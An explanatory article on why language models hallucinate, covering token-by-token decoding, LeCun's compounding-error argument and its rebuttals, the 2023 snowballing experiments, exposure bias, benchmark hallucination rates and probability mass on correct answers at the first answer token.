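# Why Language Models Hallucinate: Early Commitment, Limited Planning and the Combination of Templates

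## How a language model writes, and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models are programs that continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is right, but some of it is plausible and false, which researchers call hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested three chatbots, without web search, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked each for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three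 titles are wrong, and so are the years, since Kalai finished in 2001.

Each title looks like that of a computer science thesis from around that time and comes with a well-known university and a believable date, so a reader who asked only one of the chatbots would have had little reason to doubt it. All three models could have written "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Researchers disagree about why the models wrote a title instead, and part of the disagreement is about how these models produce text.

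### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The word "the" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take two or three. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands or more) comes next. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation.

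Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

or, for short, the product over t of P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, whatever produces them. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a distribution over complete texts always implies a distribution over continuations for every possible beginning. So the formula does not by itself make a model short-sighted. If every factor were exactly right, every complete answer would get exactly the probability it ought to have. The trouble, if there is any, has to come from how the model computes the factors or from how the decoding rule uses them.

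A toy case shows the second possibility. Suppose someone asks a model where the painter Ilse Marden comes from. (The painter and all the numbers are invented, and each word or full stop counts as one token.) For the first token the model gives "From" a probability of 0.6 and "I" a probability of 0.4. After "From" it gives Vienna 0.40, Prague 0.35 and Graz 0.25, and after any city it gives a full stop 0.9. After "I" it gives "don't" 0.9, and after that "know" 0.95. Multiplying along each path gives the complete answers:

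| Answer | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.342 |
| From Vienna. | 0.6 × 0.40 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| From Prague. | 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.9 | 0.189 |
| From Graz. | 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Anything else | | 0.118 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Here it writes "From", because its probability is 0.6 against 0.4, then "Vienna", then the full stop. It does this every time, even though "I don't know" is by far the most probable complete answer in the table. The first choice compares only first tokens, and "From" combines the probabilities of several cities, each less probable than "I don't know".

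Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. With the probabilities in the table, over a thousand runs this model would abstain about 342 times and name Vienna about 216 times. If Marden comes from Graz, greedy decoding is wrong on every run, while sampling gives the right short answer in about 135 runs and one of the two wrong ones in about 405.

Developers usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the probability of "From" rises from 0.6 to about 0.69. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

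Chatbots mostly sample, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### Inside a single step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a stack of layers, often several dozen. To produce each new token, the model runs through the stack once, from bottom to top. At every layer and every position in the text, it computes a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. It then uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

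In the standard design, the number of layers is the same for every question, so "What is two plus two?" and a request for an obscure dissertation title get the same depth of computation before the first token of the answer appears. There are exceptions. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, lists Inkling 2 Mini, which the developer Thinking Machines released in November 2026, as a looped transformer, which sends the computation through the same layers more than once.

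Once the program has added a token to the text, that token is input for every later step. The hidden states behind it are in effect input too, because later positions can draw on the states at earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Work that the model does at one position can therefore help several tokens later. Ordinary decoding never deletes a token. A model can write "sorry, that was wrong" after a false date, but the false date stays in the text, and every later probability depends on it. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, can make its mistakes in that draft and keep them out of the final answer, but the draft also grows one token at a time, with no deletions.

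Researchers often use a probe to find out what a hidden state contains. A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes the hidden state as input. Researchers train it to predict some property, such as whether the answer the model is about to write will be correct. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains that information in a form that is easy to extract, although the model might not use it when writing.

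Activation patching tests whether a hidden state has a causal effect on a model's output. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the capital of Italy. The researcher then copies a hidden state from the French run into the same layer and position in the Italian run, and lets the Italian run continue. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state helps determine the answer. If the answer doesn't change, either the information is elsewhere or the model can produce the same output in another way.

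The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which imitates documents. Given the line "The winner of the 2090 World Cup was", a base model will tend to continue with the name of a country, because such lines usually continue that way. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests and suitable responses, so that it follows instructions and answers as an assistant. Developers usually add further training on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. Much of a chatbot's tendency to abstain comes from this later training, because writers of ordinary documents seldom pose a question and then decline to answer it.

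### Which errors count

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, describes hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Other researchers define them as statements with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under this second definition, a correct guess at a birthday is a hallucination if it has no grounding, while a popular myth that the model learned from its training text may not be, even though it is false. A definition that covers both cases is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support.

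Surveys of the field often divide hallucinations by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's own prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. The dissertation titles are extrinsic. For the intrinsic kind, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. There is one D, and the prompt contained everything that anyone would need to find it. (A model receives tokens, though, and a token does not display its letters, which makes the question harder than it looks.)

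Dividing hallucinations by what the model had to work with better explains why they happen. In the dissertation example, the title may have occurred so rarely in the training text that the model never stored it. No improvement in how the model writes could then produce the title, and the best available response is to abstain. Or the model may have stored the title but failed to recall it for this wording of the question, and would have produced it after a hint or a rephrasing. Researchers can measure how often that happens. Some questions have no answer, such as a request for the title of a dissertation by someone who never wrote one, and a good response is to reject the premise.

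In all of these cases, the model confidently gives a wrong title, but the cases need different explanations. Answering too early could fully account for a failure to recall a stored fact, because a little more computation might have found it. If the model never stored the fact, answering too early can explain at most why it guessed instead of abstaining.

Many studies ignore these distinctions and count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips and misread questions. This makes grading easier because it requires only an answer key, but it also means that "hallucination rates" from two studies may measure different things.

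### How often current models hallucinate

The clearest public figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across six domains that include law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is unusual because the denominator excludes correct answers. The rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

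On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives no points for abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46.

By those figures, Fable 5.1 gets 68 of every hundred questions right and about 22 wrong, which makes its hallucination rate close to 70%. Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or answers them only in part. So Fable 5.1 gives around nine more correct answers than Carbon, but also around seventeen more false ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much a false answer would harm the user.

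The same trade-off appears between versions of one model. In September, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic reports that another of its models, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net result.

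A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is very small. When it did not have the right answer, it almost never gave a wrong one. Differences this large between models suggest that developers can largely change a model's willingness to guess separately from how many facts it holds.

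OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different kind of test, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI had the new model respond in these conversations, then checked whether the response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the settings that allow very little reasoning before the answer. OpenAI warns against reading the error rates as those of everyday use, because every conversation in the test already contained a flagged error. The test is still good evidence of progress from one model to the next.

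### Four explanations

According to the early commitment account, a model begins an answer, or a sentence that requires one, before it has computed the answer. It cannot delete what it has already written, so it completes the answer with whatever fits, and may then add more false statements to stay consistent with that answer.

A closely related account attributes hallucination to a lack of planning. It holds that the model writes each token without representing where the sentence is heading, and so reaches a point where only a name or a date can follow and it has no correct one to supply.

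A template is a pattern learned from many texts, with a fixed form and slots for different content. According to the template account, a model faced with an unfamiliar question fills a template with familiar material that does not belong together. The made-up dissertations would be examples, combining the usual form of a thesis title with common machine learning topics and a famous university.

Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that a model fitted to the distribution of text will produce some falsehoods whatever its architecture, because some facts follow no learnable pattern, and that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" then encourage it to keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues see the appeal of blaming hallucinations on openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which a model may have no valid way to finish, but from a purely statistical point of view they consider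 this no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. They acknowledge that this view leaves out computation and that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

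## How one wrong token leads to others

Ordinary decoding never deletes a token, so a mistake stays in the text and affects every probability the model computes afterwards. People often confuse two claims about hallucination that start from this fact. The first is that errors accumulate. Every token carries some risk of error, so a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake. The second is that one mistake causes more, because the model then generates justifications for it or further claims based on it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this second effect "hallucination snowballing", but *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) uses "snowballing error" for plain accumulation.

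### The argument that long answers must fail

The best-known version of the accumulation claim comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun draws all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. At every token the model has some probability e of stepping out of the smaller tree. Suppose that e is the same at every token, that a slip at one token makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely, and that there is no way back in. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

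P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 500 tokens the probability is under 1%. The result depends heavily on e:

| Length of answer | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign would help. He had in mind a system that searches for a good answer in some internal representation before putting it into words. In an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he used the argument to explain hallucination, but called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that he repeated the "doomed" line at a seminar in September 2025.

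The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions of constant risk, independence and no recovery, all of which experiments can test.

### Is the risk the same at every token?

A model is very unlikely to choose a wrong token after "the United States of", because the next word is almost always "America". In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly a model's uncertainty is spread across tokens. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, work through problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected over a million tokens of its output. For each token they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability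 spreads out.

In the example of the invented painter Ilse Marden, the model gives the first token "From" a probability of 0.6 and "I" a probability of 0.4, so the entropy is 0.673 (with natural logarithms). In the Qwen3-8B data, about four in five tokens had an entropy of at most 0.672, just below the entropy in this example. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which is roughly what you get when one token has a probability of 99.9%.

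Wang and colleagues call the most uncertain tokens forking tokens. Many are words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "because", "suppose" and "wait". The least uncertain tokens are mostly word endings, bits of code and pieces of formulas. To test whether the forking tokens matter, they changed the sampling temperature separately at those tokens and at the other tokens. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forking tokens improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

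However, a model's uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. Several continuations may be acceptable at a fork, and a model can assign a probability of 99% to a false date. The data also come from mathematics problems, where a model works out the answer, and the risky tokens may be in different places when a user asks for someone's birthday. Still, the data make it hard to believe that every token in an answer is equally likely to introduce an error.

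Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a rebuttal of LeCun on this kind of unevenness. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They take the size of k from earlier work, which found that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. They argue that as the text gets longer, e_non falls towards zero and only the key tokens matter.

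Concentrating the same total risk on fewer tokens does not make an answer more reliable. If the tokens in a 500-token answer carry an average error risk of 1% each, LeCun's formula makes the answer correct 0.7% of the time. If all that risk falls on 45 key tokens, 9% of the answer, at about 11% each, the answer is correct 0.5% of the time. It would help if the number of key tokens, k, grew more slowly than the answer's length, n. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls only as a power of n, and if k stops growing, reliability stops falling. They admit that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so these relationships are conjectures.

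The conjecture is plausible for some tasks, such as long proofs, which may depend on a few ideas with routine algebra in between. It's less plausible for factual prose, because a longer biography contains more facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and used an automatic checker to look up each statement. The checker found support for about 94.5% of the statements at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the fall was smaller, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

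Accuracy does fall with length, as LeCun would expect, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to a different cause, which they call facts exhaustion. The model first writes the facts it has learned best, and to fill 500 words it has to move on to facts it has learned less well. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, and the amount of earlier text made no difference.

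Whether the biographies count as correct also depends on whether every statement must be true or only most of them. If a biography makes 60 statements and each has an independent 10% chance of being false, it will be free of errors less than 0.2% of the time, even though nine in ten of its statements will be true on average. One false step can invalidate a whole proof, but a few false statements in a biography may mislead the reader only about those details.

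### Are errors independent?

Independence matters less to the accumulation claim than LeCun's caveat suggests. Write eₜ for the chance that token t is wrong when everything before it is right. By the chain rule,

P(no mistake in n tokens) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

This holds however the errors depend on each other. If every eₜ stays above some fixed positive number, the product still shrinks at least exponentially. It can avoid this only if eₜ falls towards zero for most of the answer, as Arbuzov and colleagues hope.

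The product contains only the error rates eₜ, which apply when all the earlier text is correct. If fₜ is the chance that token t is wrong when an earlier token is already wrong, snowballing is the claim that fₜ is larger than eₜ. A model might rarely make a first error but make many more after it, or often make a first error without becoming more error-prone afterwards. Because fₜ doesn't appear in the formula, evidence that one error leads to another supports snowballing but has no bearing on how often long answers are flawless.

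*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model of how earlier errors could affect a long piece of reasoning. Each step's failure probability is a base probability q plus a coefficient c times the sum of the failure probabilities of all earlier steps. The failure probability at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. For example, if q = 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches about 11% by step 50. The paper offers the model as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

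### Can a model recover?

The "no way back" premise can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no continuation could turn the text into a correct answer, so return is impossible by definition. But a slip that the model later corrects may never have left the tree, since the finished answer can still be right. The value of e may therefore be much smaller than the rate at which the model slips. On the looser reading, any false statement leaves the tree, and whether models return is an empirical question.

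A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, find the mistake and finish with the right one. The chance that its current answer is wrong then rises and later falls, whereas under LeCun's formula it can only rise. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader dismisses LeCun's claim by saying that "inner monologue works", a point Arbuzov and colleagues credit to the writer Gwern.

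Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, the language model has a chance e of leaving the track and a chance r of getting back on. In the long run, it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 5%, the chance of being on track is about 83% at both 100 and 500 tokens, while LeCun's formula gives 37% and 0.7%. Recovery can also come from an external checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, which can reject a bad step and have the language model try again. Miranda suggests testing which of the two curves fits real systems better.

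Recent papers still assume that recovery is impossible. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the model's text and a reference text in a way that prevents later tokens from ever reducing it. Both are right that tokens stay in place once generated, but neither assumption suits a test that grades only the final answer.

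Performance on long tasks is the most direct evidence against LeCun's conclusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. GPT-5 could do more than 2,100 of these steps in a single turn when it reasoned first, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came second, could do 432. Even if only half of GPT-5's runs at that length succeeded, LeCun's formula would put the risk of a fatal mistake at about one in 3,000 per step.

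Sinha and colleagues use the same formula as LeCun but reach a much more optimistic conclusion. A model that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to want very low error rates, but it implies that models are "doomed" only if e cannot keep falling.

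### Exposure bias

One explanation for why a model does worse after its own mistake than after clean text is called exposure bias. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes how, in pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing document from the tokens that really came before it, a method known as teacher forcing. Suppose the document reads "Marie Curie came from Warsaw" and the model gives "Paris" the highest probability. Training lowers the probability of "Paris" and raises that of "Warsaw", but the model then predicts the next token with "Warsaw" in place, so it never has to continue from its own wrong guess.

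When the model is in use, it has no document to follow. If it writes "Paris", it must continue from "Paris", and the text may look less and less like anything in the training data. Krishnamurthy describes hallucination as this kind of drift into text that remains fluent but has no support. The LessWrong post quotes a chess example from a user called Razied. A model analysing a game may write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has, a mistake not found in chess books. The model then bases its next moves on a position that does not exist.

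One commenter on the post describes the drift mathematically. If the model's probabilities differ from those of human writers by any fixed amount per token, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable as human writing as it gets longer. The post's author accepts the calculation but replies that a text can be improbable in this sense and still be coherent and true. That seems right, because the same calculation would apply to any two human writers with different habits.

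*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that, in the language models of the time, the extra errors from accumulation grew with the length of the text. Perplexity, the usual measure, misses this effect because it measures how well a model predicts the next token of human-written text. It tracked the average error per step almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997), but its correlation with the errors that built up when the model wrote on its own was only 0.40.

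The obvious remedy is to train models on mistakes followed by corrections. Razied doubted that anyone would ever collect enough examples, because there are so many ways to go wrong. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model learns from text it wrote itself, which can include answers where it made a mistake and corrected it. In a common version that Wang and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of answers to one question, a program checks them, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average.

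Exposure bias explains drift into odd or broken text more easily than it explains a coherent false argument. When a person writes that a number is not prime, the next sentence often gives its factors. A model that has learned this pattern well will also give factors after it wrongly writes that a number is not prime. Zhang and colleagues think that snowballing probably results from exposure bias, but it may result as much from the model's ability to write coherent text.

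### The snowballing experiment

When a model backs up a wrong answer with a false claim, the natural explanation is that it lacked the knowledge to do better. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues set out to find cases where that explanation fails. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, in which a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it:

- Is this number prime? All 500 numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes. A model that answers no should go on to give false factors.
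- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no, and a model that answers yes has to name someone.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can you get from one particular city to another? The right answer was again always no, and a model that answers yes should make up a flight.

They tested ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on the questions, using greedy decoding and no worked examples. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40% of the time. In the remaining cases, the answer was often clear within a few words. Whenever either model got a question wrong, it added a justification.

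When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no. In another case, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, but added that he had also studied at Pennsylvania's law school, which made its answer fit. When asked in a new session whether Hale's college was the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered that it was Bowdoin.

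Zhang and colleagues checked the wrong answers in all three sets this way, and counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in the new session. They also asked the original questions again with "Let's think step by step" added at the end.

| Questions | Wrong answers: ChatGPT | Wrong answers: GPT-4 | False claims rejected in a new session: ChatGPT | False claims rejected in a new session: GPT-4 | Wrong answers, step by step: ChatGPT | Wrong answers, step by step: GPT-4 |
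|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% | 9.4% | 3.9% |

(For ChatGPT's senator claims, the paper prints 68.6%, but the count beside it, 98 of 153, comes to 64%.)

The error rates are not typical, because all the questions in each set had the same right answer. Only about one in nine numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so a model that can't tell whether a number is prime will usually be right if it guesses "not prime". Every number on this test was prime, so that guess was always wrong. GPT-4's 83% error rate is far worse than a coin toss would give, which suggests that it tends to give the same answer regardless of the number.

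The separate check has a similar weakness. A prime has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is no, and a model biased towards "no" would pass without doing any arithmetic. ChatGPT clearly had no strong bias of this kind, since it rejected only 37% of its false factors. Such a bias is harder to rule out for GPT-4. The senator questions are better evidence because the right answer to some of the checks was yes, such as whether Hale had represented New Hampshire.

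Zhang and colleagues also did not test directly whether the first token caused the later errors, which would have meant forcing a "Yes" and looking at the explanation that followed. The contrast between the two sessions still makes it likely that the false "No" produced the false factors. Ignorance alone is a poor explanation of these results, because in most of its errors GPT-4 wrote something that it contradicted in a fresh conversation.

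### Why these questions are hard to settle in one pass

Snowballing starts with a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions that make one likely. To confirm by hand that 9677 is prime, you would try dividing it by each of the 25 primes up to 97. To find a route between two cities, you have to see where each flight lands before you can look for the next one.

A model whose first token is "Yes" or "No" has to work out the answer in a single run through its layers. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that, in such a run, a transformer with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, by doing many operations in parallel. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding routes and testing primes both fall outside that class, unless some standard conjectures in computer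 science are wrong.

The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, and as Zhang and colleagues note, it applies only above a certain level of difficulty. The flight questions involve only twelve flights, and a network with dozens of layers might well be able to search such a small map in one pass if it had been trained to. The theorem also doesn't obviously apply to the senator questions, which require the model to go through a state's senators and recall where each of them studied. A safer conclusion is that all three kinds of question took more computation than these models managed before the first token.

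Written reasoning spreads the computation over more tokens, since the model runs through its layers again for each new token and can use the intermediate results already in the text. This would explain why "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4%. Snowballing still occurred. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and in 55 of them it had written a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented a third flight to match that count.

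Making sampling more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 only reduced GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might do better, because it keeps several partial answers and compares them later, but they couldn't test it through OpenAI's interface.

### Does snowballing happen in newer models?

*HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, reuses the senator and flight question sets. Other recent studies test the mechanism on different tasks and deliberately insert mistakes into the text, which tests cause and effect more cleanly than the 2023 experiment did.

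In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a history of its supposed earlier answers, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. They counted a turn as right if the model added correctly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The more mistakes the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but reasoning models were not affected.

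In the biographies, by contrast, an early error had little effect on the accuracy of what followed. Zhao and colleagues altered the facts in GPT-4o's opening sentence and had the model continue from the false version. One altered sentence gave Harrison Ford's date of birth as 14 July 1943 instead of 13 July 1942. The share of supported statements fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% over everything after the opening. In ordinary biographies, a false statement was slightly more likely to be followed by another (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no significant link with statements further on.

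The difference probably arises because later text depends more on some mistakes than on others. Little in the rest of a film star's biography has to agree with the exact date of birth. In the questions about primes and senators, the next sentence is meant to support the wrong answer. A long record of wrong totals looks like the work of someone bad at sums, so a model that continues the pattern will produce more wrong totals.

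*PHRBench* (2026) tests newer models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, adding background that is either true or contains one planted falsehood. Across 18 models, the falsehood lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average compared with the true background, and relatively few responses both corrected it and reached the right answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Its responses averaged about 45 tokens, so it wrote out little reasoning. But the falsehood here is part of the question, so relying on it is not quite the same as what GPT-4 did with 9677, when it built on its own wrong answer.

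These three studies show that mistakes in the text can still lower the accuracy of what follows. None of them has models judge their own false claims in a new session, the step that distinguished snowballing from ignorance in 2023. They do not show how often a 2026 model, on its own, defends a wrong answer with a claim it would otherwise reject.

### Length, answer order and self-checking

If accumulation is the main problem, a longer answer should be more likely to contain an error, whatever it is about. Snowballing should make length matter mainly when the answer starts with an error. A model that answers "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime has made one false statement, and asking it to explain adds false factors. The same request after a correct "Yes" should add far fewer false statements. A study could test this by asking for explanations of various lengths and counting false statements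 separately for right and wrong answers.

LeCun's formula and snowballing give opposite predictions about the effect of reasoning before answering. The formula takes no account of order, so reasoning first should lower accuracy because it makes the response longer. In the 2023 experiment, reasoning first greatly raised accuracy. Snowballing predicts this, because the reasoning is not conditioned on a "No" that the model has already written. But step-by-step prompting both postpones the answer and gives the model more computation before it, so either could explain the improvement.

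Self-checking can mean running the model several times and taking the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which this raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. The method can work even when most runs go wrong. If only 37% of runs are right but the wrong ones all give different answers, the right answer is still the most common. Arbuzov and colleagues are therefore wrong to count the gain against LeCun on the grounds that errors which compounded uniformly would spoil every run.

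Snowballing predicts that a model should judge a claim better in a new session than with its own wrong answer still in the context. A new session should help only if the model has learned the relevant fact. For example, GPT-4 falsely said that Willis Smith, a North Carolina senator, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked about Smith in a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he had graduated in 1917.

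## Giving a wrong answer when the right one was available

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session, but this only shows what a model writes in a different conversation. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also check how much probability it gave the right answer just before it began a wrong one.

### Adding up the ways to begin the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) made this check for short factual questions in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. The commitment step is their term for the position where the model writes the first token of its answer. In a short reply, that is usually the first token of the reply.

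Many answers have several names, and each name may begin with a different token. For each question, Yeom and colleagues took every accepted name from the answer key (typically 5 to 20 of them), varied the capital letters and the space in front, and noted the first token of each version. This gave a set S of usually 12 to 20 tokens that can begin the right answer. P_mass is the total probability of that set at the commitment step, t:

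P_mass = Σ P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every token v in S

Their example is a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, in Moscow. These were the main candidates for the first token:

| First token | Begins an accepted name? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | no | 0.312 |
| Saint | yes | 0.244 |
| C | yes | 0.131 |
| St | yes | 0.115 |

The three fitting tokens add up to 0.490, and Yeom and colleagues give P_mass as 0.501, presumably because a few rarer tokens also fit. About half of the probability is therefore on tokens that begin the right answer. Greedy decoding still writes "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because it picks the single most probable token, and none of the fitting tokens reaches the 0.312 of "Mos". The right answer loses because its probability is split among several first tokens, whereas in the example of the invented painter Ilse Marden, several answers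 shared the first token "From", which won on their combined probability.

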